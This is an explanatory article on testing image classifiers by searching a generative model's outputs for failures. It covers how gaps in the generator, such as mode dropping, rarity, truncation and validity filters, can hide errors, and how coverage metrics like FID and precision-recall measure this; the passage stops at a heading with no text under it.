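# How Gaps in Generative Models Hide Failures from Worst-Case Robustness Search

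## Searching a generator's outputs for a model's failures

A worst-case robustness search tests a trained model, most often a neural network that classifies images, by looking for the input on which it does worst. If a long search finds no failures, the tester takes that as evidence that the model is robust. An ordinary test instead measures the model's average accuracy on labelled images that it did not see in training. Worst-case search grew out of work on adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered so slightly that a person hardly notices, but that the model gets wrong.

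Write f for the tested model, y for the correct label and L for the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The search is then an attempt to solve

maximise L(f(x), y) over all x in S

where S, the search set, holds every input that the search can reach. What a result means depends heavily on what S contains.

In the classic version, S is a small ball of pixel changes around one image. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) describe a typical set-up in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. They start from a test image, let every pixel change by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, follow the gradient of the loss for up to 40 steps, try again from several random starting points, and stop as soon as the predicted label changes. The ball is easy to define, but it is local, so any claim about the model rests on the few images the tester picked. It also consists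 mostly of noise patterns that no camera would record.

The alternative is to search the outputs of a generator, a trained model G that turns a latent code z (a vector of numbers) into an image. If z may range over a region Z, the search set becomes

S = {G(z) : z in Z}

The idea goes back to at least 2017. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) recounts how that method, the 2017 Robust Manifold Defense, broke an earlier defence by searching a generator's outputs for worst cases. In such a search, S reaches far beyond the neighbourhood of one photograph, but it contains only what G can make.

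### How generators learn, and how one draws from them

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of networks in competition. The discriminator D receives a mixture of real and generated images and learns to tell them apart, while the generator learns to produce images that D accepts as real. *Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis* (2016) gives the game as

min over G, max over D of E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

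with x drawn from the data and z from a simple distribution. After training, sampling takes one step: draw z and compute G(z). In theory the game has its optimum exactly where the generated distribution equals the data distribution, and a generator at that optimum would leave nothing out. But the proof of convergence, according to the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), needs both players to update their strategies directly as functions. Real GANs update network weights, and for those, as *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, the classical conditions for global convergence fail. The guarantee belongs to an idealised GAN, which is not the one that a tester downloads.

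A variational autoencoder (VAE), which *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013) introduced, has an encoder that maps each training image to a distribution q over latent codes and a decoder that maps codes back to images. Training maximises

E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The expectation rewards the decoder for rebuilding the training image. The KL term, which measures how much two distributions differ, penalises codes that stray from a simple prior p(z), usually a Gaussian. *Habitizing Diffusion Planning for Efficient and Effective Decision Making* (2025) explains that this penalty makes it possible, after training, to draw z from the prior and decode it into a new image. Testers often keep the encoder as well, so that they can start from the latent code of a real image.

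Diffusion models, whose standard form comes from *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), generate images by removing noise. During training, the algorithm corrupts an image over many small steps until only noise remains. At step n it multiplies the pixel values by √(1 − βₙ) and adds Gaussian noise of variance βₙ. A network receives the corrupted image and the step number and learns to predict the noise in the image. Sampling starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. In a search, z is the starting noise, together with any fresh noise the sampler adds later. The starting noise alone has as many numbers as the image. As Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) explain in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, latent diffusion models reduce that count by running the whole process in a compressed space learned by an encoder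 and decoder.

### One search, step by step

In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Fijalkow and Gupta (2019) give a simple procedure that uses MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and a generator G₈ for the digit 8. The aim is to find an 8 that f classifies as another digit, such as a 3.

1. Draw a latent code z from a Gaussian and generate the image G₈(z).
2. Run f on the image and note the score that f gives to class 3.
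3. Try ten small random changes to z. Generate an image for each, score it, and keep the change that raises the score for 3 the most, if any does.
4. Repeat from the new z, for up to 16 rounds.
5. Stop when the label that f gives to the current image differs from the label it gave to the starting image. If the rounds run out first, draw a fresh z.

This is the black-box form, which only requires running both networks. In the white-box form, the tester computes the gradient of the score through f and then through G₈, and moves z along it. Both forms found failures in under a minute.

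Every output of G₈ counts as an 8, so the outputs don't need to be labeled individually. This assumes that G₈ makes only 8s, which can be false.

A search may also begin from a real image x. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, write this as maximising L(f(G(z′)), y) over all z′ within a distance ε of I(x), where I is an inverse mapping from images to codes. The search actually starts from G(I(x)), the generator's reconstruction of x. If G cannot reproduce x, the tester is searching around a different image, and the formula has no term that measures the difference.

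### The data manifold and its stand-in

This approach relies on the manifold hypothesis, the claim that real images fill only a thin, low-dimensional surface within the enormous space of possible pixel arrays. Failures from pixel balls tend to lie off that surface. Stutz and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial examples leave it almost at right angles. In experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) found that off-manifold failures sit much closer to the original image than on-manifold ones do, which explains why a pixel search ends up off the surface. On-manifold changes are larger and visibly meaningful, such as a missing tail on an 8.

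For Stutz and colleagues, an on-manifold adversarial example for an image x with label y is an altered version x̃ such that

f(x̃) ≠ y, while p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other label y′

where p is the true distribution of the data. In words, the model gets x̃ wrong, and y is still the most probable label. The condition on p rules out a 5 that has turned into a 6 on the way, since a model that calls it a 6 is right. These failures are ordinary generalisation errors in the authors' view, mistakes on inputs that could actually turn up.

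Nobody knows p. We have only a finite set of photographs, and the surface on which they lie is unknown. Xiao and colleagues say this directly and use a trained generator instead. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), which deals with a different use of GANs, distinguishes the data manifold from the generator manifold and calls them only "hopefully similar".

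Stutz and colleagues did build one dataset, FONTS, for which they knew the true manifold. It consists of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated by known amounts, so the latent code is the list of those choices and the search set can match the true input set exactly. For handwritten characters, clothing and faces, they had to train a VAE-GAN hybrid for each class. Some of the resulting images were poor, including an irregular "A" that they concede lies off the true manifold. Training classifiers on on-manifold failures improved accuracy, but the gain shrank as the data became harder to approximate. They write that the benefit depends on how well the generator matches the true distribution, which they explain as how realistic its images are. But a generator can also fail to match the distribution by leaving out real images, and people can't spot these omissions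 by looking at its outputs, as they can a malformed "A".

### Why testers like the method

The main attraction of searching a generator's outputs is realism. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, examined three tools that generate tests by altering inputs directly, and judged on average 42% of the tests invalid. Each invalid test is a false alarm that a developer has to sort through. The figure is uncertain, though, because they judged validity with a generative model, a VAE trained on the same data as the tested network, and rejected whatever it scored as improbable. They would also have rejected a real image of a kind that the VAE had learned badly.

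The latent space is also small. Stutz and colleagues searched a ten-dimensional box, with each coordinate between −2 and 2, whereas an MNIST-sized image has 784 pixels. Diffusion models without compression lack this advantage. The set S is also convenient for mathematical proof. One can join G and f into a single network that takes z as input. Whether f errs anywhere on S then becomes a question about a box or line segment of inputs, which existing verification tools can handle.

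Testers put the method to three uses. They look for failures, as in the digit search above. They also train against the failures they find, choosing the weights of f to minimise the worst loss over the latent neighbourhood of each training image. Xiao and colleagues compared models trained in this way with models trained against pixel search, and then attacked both kinds by both routes:

| Data | Trained against | Accuracy under pixel search | Accuracy under latent search |
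|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | pixel search | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| MNIST | latent search | 2.11% | 96.78% |
| CIFAR-10 | pixel search | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | latent search | 3.21% | 26.66% |
| ImageNet | pixel search | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| ImageNet | latent search | 0.03% | 27.53% |

Training on both kinds of failure at once kept MNIST accuracy near 96% under either attack, so the two kinds of robustness do not conflict there. But a model that looks almost perfect over one search set can fail badly over another, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to do better on real images that the generator does not produce.

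The most ambitious use of a generator is to prove that S contains no failures. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020) computes provable bounds on the probability that a network behaves correctly along a line segment between two latent codes. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) first adjusts G so that moving z in a given direction changes one visible property smoothly. The altered images then all correspond to one segment of the latent space, which an existing verifier can process. Engineers have applied the same approach to controllers that steer by camera. Such a proof is stronger than any search because it covers every z in the region, but it still applies only to G's outputs.

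### Robustness defined through a generator

Up to this point the generator is a tool for finding things. Fijalkow and Gupta went further in 2019 and wrote it into the definition of robustness. Their complaint was that existing verification is local, a check on the surroundings of one image at a time. What one wants is a statement about every real-life image of every category, and the obstacle is the word "every". They proposed to let the generator do the quantifying. A classifier f is (ε, δ)-robust with respect to generators G_c, one for each category c, if for each c

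P(f(G_c(z′)) = c for all z′ with ‖z′ − z‖ ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

where z is Gaussian noise. So if one draws a random code, then with probability at least 1 − δ the classifier gets right every image whose code lies within ε of it. One can estimate the probability by sampling, and 10,000 draws give a precision of about 0.01. Each draw needs a full local verification, however, at a cost of dozens of seconds to a few minutes, so in practice the authors looked for counterexamples.

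The definition depends on three assumptions about generators, which the authors list. They tested whether the images are realistic by showing 100 generated digits to five people, who correctly identified 96 of them. They tested whether nearby codes give similar images with a random walk through the latent space. They did not measure whether generators produce a wide variety of images, but cite the general success of GANs and a website of synthetic faces as support.

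The paper's own results suggest that this mattered. One mid-sized classifier scored 99.76% on the ordinary test set and 99.15% on the outputs of a GAN trained on standard MNIST. It scored 93.16% on the outputs of a GAN trained on digits with added rotations, shears and shifts. Some of that drop may come from worse images, but the plainer GAN probably seldom made tilted and sheared digits, so a search of its outputs had little chance of finding those errors. To check how much the results depend on the generator, the researchers trained two GANs by the same procedure on disjoint halves of a larger digit set, and got nearly the same results from both. This is only limited reassurance, because two generators with the same design, trained in the same way on similar data, would probably leave out the same kinds of digits.

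### Current practice

*Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) introduces LATTE, a recent example of such a search. LATTE uses a VQ-VAE, a VAE whose codes must come from a fixed codebook, here with 512 entries. It encodes a real image, the seed, and picks an "anchor", the code of a real image from another class. It moves three tenths of the way from the seed's code to the anchor, replaces the result with the nearest codebook entries, decodes it and feeds the image to the tested model. It uses no gradients or repeated refinement. An image counts as a failure if the model's prediction for it differs from its prediction for the seed or, in a variant with two models, if the models disagree on it. Duan, Dwyer and Yang call these failures signs of instability, not definite errors.

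The tool does well by its own measures. On LeNet-4, a small digit classifier, it found an average of 2,982 failures, compared with 2,451 and 322 for two earlier latent-space tools given the same seeds and budget. It found at least one failure from every seed. The counts are somewhat rough, since the figure for the related LeNet-5 is 2,875 in the main results but over 4,300 in a later experiment at the same setting. The tool searches only decoded points at a fixed fraction of the way between real images, so it covers only part of what the decoder can make.

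Duan and colleagues chose their generator using two scores. Fréchet Inception Distance compares the mean and covariance of image features in the real and generated sets, and Density measures whether generated images fall where real ones are common. Neither measures the share of real images that the VQ-VAE can reproduce. The paper's discussion of threats to validity covers ambiguous predictions and other kinds of task, but not real images that the generator cannot make.

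Weissl and colleagues come closer to the issue with HyNeA, which searches with a diffusion model. They object to an earlier way of steering such models because the tests it can generate are "bounded by the coverage of the conditioning data", the paired examples used to train the model to follow a control signal. HyNeA doesn't need those examples. It keeps the diffusion model frozen and, for each test, adjusts a small attached network until the image makes the tested model fail. That removes one limit on S, but the search can still reach only images that the frozen model and the attached network can produce together.

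*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 papers in which "coverage" mostly means how thoroughly a set of tests exercises the tested model, for instance what share of its neurons the tests activate. Tests can score high on this measure and still leave large gaps in the inputs. Invalid tests can even raise the score, as in one example from Dola and colleagues where they raised neuron coverage from 0.692 to 0.808. For a worst-case search, the relevant coverage is how much of the true input set (the real inputs over which someone wants to claim robustness) lies in S.

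Suppose G never produces some kind of real image, or produces it so rarely that the search doesn't find it. Researchers call this omission mode dropping. The tested model may fail on every image of that kind, and the tester will still get the same empty list of failures as if the model had handled them all. To interpret an empty list, the tester therefore needs to know which real inputs S leaves out.

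## Four ways a real input can be missing from the search

Some people write a 7 with a short bar across the stem. Suppose a classifier misreads all such sevens, and a tester who searches a generator's outputs never finds out. The search could miss these sevens for four reasons.

1. No latent code produces a barred seven. The input is *unreachable*.
2. Some codes do produce one, but random draws almost never hit them. The input is *rare*.
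3. The generator can draw barred sevens, but the tester's own settings rule them out. The codes may lie outside the permitted region Z, or a filter may throw the images away. The input is *excluded*.
4. Barred sevens are in the search set, but the optimiser ends up somewhere else. The input is *overlooked*.

Only unreachable and excluded inputs belong to the missed region, the part of the true input set that S does not contain. Searching cannot find them until someone changes the generator or the settings. Rare and overlooked inputs are in S, so a longer or better search could find them.

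### How close is close enough

These definitions depend on what it means for G to "produce" an input, and requiring an exact match, pixel for pixel, is too strict. For example, a generator might turn a code of 100 numbers into an image of 784 pixels. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) proved in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* that a network built from the usual kinds of layer maps its codes into a countable collection of surfaces, none with more dimensions than the code. Surfaces of at most 100 dimensions have no volume in a 784-dimensional space, much as a line has no area. The share of pixel space that S fills is therefore zero, however good the generator is.

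The proof requires the generator to be an ordinary network. Some curves fill a whole square, and *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017) points out that a small latent space does not by itself stop an arbitrary function from reaching every point in a larger output space. But a generator that is both differentiable and invertible needs at least as many latent dimensions as output dimensions.

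Measuring coverage only along the thin surface where real images may also lie doesn't help. Arjovsky and Bottou showed that if one shifts two such surfaces by tiny independent random amounts, their overlap has measure zero within each, with probability 1. Similarly, two curves drawn on paper may cross at a few points but will hardly ever run along each other. By the exact standard, nearly every generator therefore misses nearly every real image. A close match is still possible in principle. *Universality Theorems for Generative Models* (2019) proves that, for any two data surfaces of the same dimension, some networks map one almost onto the other. The proof does not address whether ordinary training would find them.

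So every claim about coverage needs a tolerance r. A real input x counts as covered if

min over z in Z of ‖G(z) − x‖ ≤ r

where the left-hand side is the projection distance. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, adopt this approach for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. Their images have only 8 × 16 pixels, and changing one pixel from white to black gives a distance of 1. But one gets the same distance if all 128 pixels are off by about 0.09. The first change might remove part of a runway marking, while the second is a slight change in brightness. A value of r therefore means little until someone has looked at the pairs of images it treats as equivalent. Nor does a small r guarantee that the tested model gives x and its nearest output the same answer.

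Some generators, by contrast, can represent any image. A normalizing flow consists of invertible steps, and, as *Image Generation Models* (2026) explains, its latent code has the same dimension as the image, so it can run backwards from any image to a code. *Invertible generative models for inverse problems* (2019) describes such models as having zero representation error, even for images far from the training data. A diffusion sampler that adds no fresh noise along the way can also run backwards from any image in its idealised form, with infinitely small steps. Latent diffusion models lack this property because every image still has to come out of the decoder.

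If Z is unlimited, a flow has no unreachable inputs, but S then also contains television static and all the pixel noise that testers wanted to avoid. They have to restrict the codes or set a minimum density, and that choice determines what the search covers. A flow at least makes the density computable:

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(∂z/∂x)|

The last term accounts for how much the mapping stretches or squeezes space around x. *Solving Inverse Problems with a Flow-based Noise Model* (2020) notes that a flow can still generate unusual images, with lower probability. But density does not reliably show what belongs in S. Dola and colleagues warn that some generative models assign higher density to data from outside the training distribution than to the data they were trained on. For example, a VAE trained on the photographs in CIFAR-10 can assign higher density to pictures of house numbers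 than to those photographs. A density threshold high enough to exclude the house numbers would also exclude many of the photographs.

### What rarity does to a search

Suppose that barred sevens make up 1% of real data but only 0.01% of generated data, and that the tester draws 10,000 images at random. The probability that none of them is a barred seven is

(1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 0.37

At the true rate of 1%, the chance of seeing no barred sevens in 10,000 draws would be 0.99^10,000, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The tester would expect about 100 at that rate but gets one on average from the generative model. At the model's rate, the tester needs about 30,000 draws for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

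Even a search that draws a barred seven may not find a failure. If the model misreads only a tenth of barred sevens, then 10,000 draws from this generator contain no failure with probability 90%. If the generator produced barred sevens at their true rate, that probability would be about 0.005%. Whether an input counts as rare therefore depends on the number of draws as well as the generator. With N draws, the tester can easily miss any kind of input that the generator produces with a probability not well above 1/N.

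Exhaustive verification covers even the inputs that random sampling would almost never draw. Katz and colleagues divide the aircraft's possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells, and for each cell they compute bounds on the steering command over every permitted latent code. If G can generate an odd-looking runway from some permitted code, the proof covers that runway. But this only works for a bounded latent region. Gaussian codes have no outer limit, so whoever runs the verification has to choose one, and that excludes the rare inputs whose codes lie in the far tail.

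Guarantees that allow a small probability of failure are less helpful. Fijalkow and Gupta's definition, for instance, tolerates failure on a share δ of latent codes. Suppose δ is 0.5% and a classifier misreads every barred seven. The classifier violates the definition if the generator for sevens draws them barred 1% of the time, but it can pass if the generator does so 0.01% of the time, as long as few other codes lie within ε of those that produce barred sevens.

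A gradient search falls between random sampling and verification. It can climb from a common seven to a rare barred one if the loss rises along the way, and then the barred seven's low probability hardly matters. But if well-classified images separate the two, the loss doesn't guide the search across them, and the tester again depends on a lucky starting point.

### Mode dropping, mode collapse and missing data

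Mode dropping, the usual term for omissions, covers both unreachable and rare inputs. Arjovsky and Bottou use it for large regions where the density of real data is high and the generated density is "small or zero". Li and Malik (2018) refer to low density in *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs*. The difference between a very small density and zero matters little in practice if a tester only draws samples, but it determines whether a verifier's proof includes the input. So knowing that a GAN drops a mode is not enough to tell whether a more thorough search would help.

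Mode collapse is easier to notice than a single missing mode, because a collapsed generator concentrates on a few kinds of output and a page of its samples looks repetitive. If a generator draws hundreds of styles of digit and lacks one, its samples still look varied. Li and Malik argue that people miss such gaps because nobody can remember a large training set well enough to notice that the samples are less diverse. They also point out that a weak model can score well on realism by devoting all its capacity to a few modes.

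Sometimes the training data lacked the input. Li and Malik stress that the theory of GANs assumes access to the true data distribution, whereas actual training uses only a finite set of examples. The aircraft generator learned from 10,000 simulated images of a 200-metre stretch of one runway, and Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work. Even if the generator reproduced every training image perfectly, we would learn nothing about how the controller behaves in rain. We could not detect this gap by comparing the generator's images with the training set, or fix it by training better on the same images.

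An input can still be reachable when the training data has no examples like it. The flow in *Invertible generative models for inverse problems* was trained only on photographs of faces, but it has a code for every image of the right size. A GAN with a small latent space is not guaranteed to have a code for every image.

### When the optimiser is at fault

When a search fails to find an input, it is hard to tell whether the generator cannot produce it or the search missed it. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) tested whether gradient descent on z could recover 100 images that a generator had produced. Each image had a known latent code, so its projection distance was zero. The method had worked on five-layer generators in earlier research, but on a 15-layer Progressive GAN, which makes much more detailed scenes, it recovered neither the codes nor the images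 accurately. Starting from an encoder's guess improved the results only slightly.

The projection distance that an optimiser reports is therefore an upper bound on the true distance, which may be much smaller. A tester who treats the reported value as the true distance may call an input unreachable when the optimiser got stuck.

Bau and colleagues got around the problem by keeping only the generator's later layers, G_f, and searching over the inputs to those layers instead of over z. G_f can produce every image that G can, so any image G_f cannot produce is also unreachable for G. The shorter network is also far easier to search, and it reproduced generated images with over 99% accuracy. If an object is still missing from the reconstruction of a real photograph, the optimiser is therefore unlikely to be the cause.

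This is strong evidence, but not proof. The method was accurate on the generator's own images, but real photographs may be harder to fit. It also penalises solutions that are far from the encoder's first guess. And a good reconstruction does not show that G can produce the image, because G_f can produce images that no code z leads to.

Finding a failure is easier than recovering one particular image, because any misread barred seven counts. The recovery experiment therefore probably overstates how often a search for failures misses them. It is most relevant when failures are few and confined to a small part of the latent space, which is also when a worst-case search matters most.

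### Limits that testers set themselves

Testers mostly exclude inputs to get rid of invalid outputs. An invalid output is the reverse of a missing input. It is in S but not in the true input set, and it raises a false alarm, whereas a missing input hides a failure. One generator can have both faults, but testers notice only the false alarms, which can be numerous. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022), 220 people judged images from five test tools. One of the tools, Sinvad, searches a generative model's latent space for images that the tested model gets wrong. People accepted 90% of its house-number images as valid, but only 9% of the accepted images still showed the intended digit, so the "failures" in the rest were not misclassifications.

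The simplest remedy is to shrink Z. Katz and colleagues trained their generator with two latent numbers, each between −1 and 1, but verified the controller only for values between −0.8 and 0.8 because codes near the edge often gave images with artefacts. This keeps 64% of the original area. They report that their recall metric, which measures how near the generator comes to the training images, hardly worsened. Applied to 100 latent numbers, the same cut would keep only about two codes in ten billion. That figure exaggerates the loss, since many excluded codes have close equivalents inside the smaller range, but a tester still cannot assume that a small cut to each number's range has a small effect when the latent space is large.

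Another remedy is a validity filter, such as the VAE that Dola and colleagues used to judge whether test inputs were valid. The filter encodes an image, decodes a sampled code into a distribution over images, and rejects the original if its probability under that distribution falls below a threshold. As examples of invalid inputs, they used pictures of clothing for the digit filter and CIFAR-10 for the house-number filter, then chose the threshold that best separated the valid dataset from the invalid one. A threshold chosen this way may not separate unusual but valid digits from malformed ones.

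On ordinary test images, the filter wrongly rejected 0.3% of the handwritten digits and 2.4% of the house numbers. The roughly 600 rejected house-number photographs were probably unusual ones, the kind a worst-case search is meant to find.

Which tests are rejected also depends on the generative model. The VAE rejected less than 1% of the tests that one tool made for one of the digit classifiers, while PixelCNN++, a model that predicts an image pixel by pixel, rejected all of them.

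*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* compared this filter with human judgement. Of 75 altered digits that both assessors recognised as digits, the filter rejected 65. Many had grey in the background, whereas MNIST backgrounds are always black. The filter also rejected all 46 of another tool's redrawn house numbers that people had accepted. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it accepted every image, including four Sinvad images that both assessors had called invalid. All these images were manufactured, so the counts don't show how many real photographs a filter would wrongly reject. They do suggest that this filter would probably reject a photographed digit on grey paper.

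### Truncation, and why it can raise the failure count

Truncation is another way to exclude inputs. It is common in StyleGAN, a family of GANs that first converts z into an intermediate code w. Truncation pulls this code towards the average code w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄), with ψ between 0 and 1

At ψ = 1 nothing changes, and at ψ = 0.5 every code moves halfway to the average. This makes the images more typical and realistic but less varied.

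One would expect this to hide failures. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) tested the effect in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, using StyleGAN2 generators for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Their main method starts from a truncated image, blends in features of a rival class, and looks for the smallest blend that changes the classifier's answer. They collected 25 such images for each setting, and two people judged whether each was still a valid example of its original class.

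In the table below, variety is the average perceptual distance between confirmed failures. The failure columns show the number of confirmed failures out of the number of starting codes, or seeds. In the adaptive setting, the tool lowers ψ step by step for each seed until the image passes an automatic check.

| ψ | MNIST variety | MNIST failures | Fashion-MNIST variety | Fashion-MNIST failures | CIFAR-10 variety | CIFAR-10 failures |
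|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.194 | 11 of 504 (2.2%) | 0.240 | 23 of 431 (5.3%) | 0.424 | 13 of 275 (4.7%) |
| 0.9 | 0.224 | 12 of 518 (2.3%) | 0.236 | 24 of 502 (4.8%) | 0.404 | 13 of 249 (5.2%) |
| 0.8 | 0.215 | 16 of 461 (3.5%) | 0.173 | 25 of 718 (3.5%) | 0.400 | 16 of 252 (6.3%) |
| 0.7 | 0.190 | 14 of 549 (2.6%) | 0.203 | 25 of 706 (3.5%) | 0.406 | 15 of 249 (6.0%) |
| 0.6 | 0.152 | 20 of 455 (4.4%) | 0.166 | 24 of 392 (6.1%) | 0.383 | 17 of 158 (10.7%) |
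| 0.5 | 0.143 | 17 of 448 (3.8%) | 0.170 | 25 of 526 (4.8%) | 0.338 | 16 of 118 (13.5%) |
| adaptive | 0.252 | 15 of 161 (9.3%) | 0.214 | 22 of 169 (13.0%) | 0.421 | 13 of 255 (5.1%) |

Between no truncation and ψ = 0.6, variety fell and the failure rate rose on all three datasets. The rate roughly doubled on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The trend is less clear on Fashion-MNIST, where the rate dropped before it rose.

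Truncation can raise the failure rate while reducing coverage, because the two measure different things. The failure rate measures how many seeds the tester needs for each confirmed failure, and it would be just as high if every failure were the same kind of malformed 4. Coverage is the range of different kinds of failure the search can find at all.

The extra failures had different sources on the two datasets. On MNIST, the search needed almost as many seeds to collect its 25 images at ψ = 0.6 as at ψ = 1.0, but people accepted 20 of the images rather than 11, so nearly all of the gain came from fewer invalid images. On CIFAR-10, the acceptance rate barely changed, but the search needed fewer than half as many seeds at ψ = 0.5 as at ψ = 1.0. Merabishvili and colleagues observe that truncation sometimes gives a noticeable score to a rival class that previously had almost none, which opens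 a new direction for the search.

The automatic check also excludes inputs. At ψ = 1.0, a seed passes only if the tested classifier already assigns its image to the intended class with enough confidence. An image that fails may simply be a bad drawing. But if the generator draws a good barred seven and the classifier calls it a 1, the tool discards the kind of failure it was built to find. The adaptive setting recovers some rejected seeds by truncating them. On MNIST, 12 of its 15 confirmed failures came from these seeds, so the check had been rejecting some of the most productive ones. However, the recovered images are less extreme versions of the originals, which remain untested.

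These results come from only 25 images per setting and two annotators. On CIFAR-10, the difference between 52% and 64% accepted is three images. The variety scores are just as uncertain because each comes from 11 to 25 images, and on MNIST variety actually rose at ψ = 0.9. Merabishvili and colleagues did not test ψ below 0.5, partly because strong truncation can cause mode collapse and make validity look better than it is. They measured variety only among the failures they found, so the scores cannot show which failures truncation kept the search from finding.

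## Measuring how much of the real data a generator covers

A coverage metric computes a score from N real images and M images drawn from the generator. Testers use these samples because they can't compare the search set S with the true input set directly. Both sets are infinite, and nobody has a full description of the true input set.

Most metrics compare images by their features instead of their pixels. The features are the activations of a late layer, often several thousand numbers, in a network trained for another task, usually classifying ImageNet photographs. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) explain the reason in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*. Shifting an image by a single pixel can move it far in pixel space, even though a person would see no difference. In feature space, images that look alike should lie close together.

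### Why FID does not show what is missing

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), one of the two scores that Duan and colleagues used to choose LATTE's generator, fits one Gaussian to the real features and another to the generated ones, and measures how far apart the two are:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

Here μ is a mean, Σ a covariance matrix, and Tr the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With one feature, the formula reduces to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)². Suppose the real data have a standard deviation of 1 and two generators both get the mean right. One has a standard deviation of 0.5, so its outputs vary too little. The other has a standard deviation of 1.5, which makes many of its outputs unlike any real data. Both have an FID of 0.25, but a robustness search would miss failures with the first generator and report false ones with the second.

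*Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018) found trained GANs with similar FIDs but different faults. Of two generators of handwritten digits, with FIDs of 32 and 29, one drew realistic digits but only some of the ten, while the other drew apparently all ten, but poorly. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) found that FID rated a version of StyleGAN with good but less varied faces about as highly as one whose faces were nearly all broken. A generator can also get a good FID while missing much of the variety in a class such as lemons, because photographs of lemons differ so little from one another.

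Small omissions hardly affect FID. Suppose that 1% of sevens are barred, and that these lie three standard deviations from plain ones along one feature. A generator that makes perfect plain sevens and no barred ones then has an FID of about 0.003. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues observed that StyleGAN's FID can vary by up to 14% between consecutive training iterations. At an FID of 3, a 14% change is more than a hundred times the effect of omitting every barred seven.

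### The precision-recall curve

Sajjadi and colleagues proposed measuring quality and variety separately. Let P be the distribution of real data and Q that of generated data. The generator has precision α at recall β if there is a shared distribution μ such that

P = βμ + (1 − β)ν_P and Q = αμ + (1 − α)ν_Q

for some leftover distributions ν_P and ν_Q. The leftover ν_P is the real data that the generator misses, and ν_Q is what it makes up. If the real data consist of two equally common kinds and the generator makes only one of them, perfectly, then μ is that kind, precision is 1 and recall is 0.5.

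When a generator makes every kind but in the wrong proportions, there is more than one way to choose μ. Say that barred sevens are 1% of real sevens and 0.01% of generated ones. With μ = Q, all of the generator's output counts as good, and recall is 0.99. With μ = P, recall is 1 but precision is only 0.01, because any larger share of the output would have to contain more barred sevens than the generator makes. Sajjadi and colleagues therefore report the whole curve. If the images fall into a finite number of categories ω, it consists of the points

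α(λ) = Σ min(λP(ω), Q(ω)) and β(λ) = Σ min(P(ω), Q(ω)/λ)

for all λ above 0, where the sums run over the categories. Their algorithm has five steps:

1. Extract features for both sets of images.
2. Pool them and sort them into 20 clusters with k-means, a standard method that groups nearby points.
3. Count what share of the real images, and what share of the generated ones, falls into each cluster.
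4. Treat the clusters as categories and compute α and β for a range of λ.
5. Repeat several times, since k-means starts at random, and average the curves.

A test of the method compared real images from five classes with a second set of real images that stood in for the generator's output. Recall fell when the second set lacked some of the five classes, and precision fell when it contained additional classes. FID got worse in both cases.

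However, twenty clusters are too coarse for the failures that a worst-case search is meant to find. A group that makes up 1% of the data will rarely get its own cluster. If barred sevens share a cluster with plain sevens, the generator can replace every barred seven with a plain one without changing the cluster counts.

### Recall from nearest neighbours

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues dropped the clusters and drew a ball around each generated image in feature space. The ball's radius is the distance to that image's k-th nearest neighbour among the other generated images. Together, the balls are an estimate of the region that the generator can reach, and recall is the share of real images inside it:

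recall = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[xᵢ lies in B(yⱼ, NND_k(yⱼ)) for at least one j]

where xᵢ is a real image's feature vector, yⱼ a generated one's, NND_k the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, B(y, r) the ball of radius r around y, and 1[...] equals 1 if the statement holds and 0 if it doesn't. Precision is the same calculation with the two sets swapped. The authors used 50,000 images of each kind and k = 3. When they truncated StyleGAN until it produced only its average face, recall fell to zero, as it should.

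Outliers can inflate recall because the generated images set the size of the balls. An isolated generated image, often a malformed one, gets a very large ball that can include real images unlike it. Naeem and colleagues separated outliers from ordinary StyleGAN images, then added them back at about one outlier for every ten ordinary images. Recall rose by more than 11% for faces and more than 15% for bedrooms.

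Recall values are also hard to interpret. When Naeem and colleagues drew both the "real" and the "generated" sample from the same 64-dimensional Gaussian, recall was 0.67. A recall of 0.67 could therefore mean that a generator misses a third of the data or none of it.

### The coverage metric

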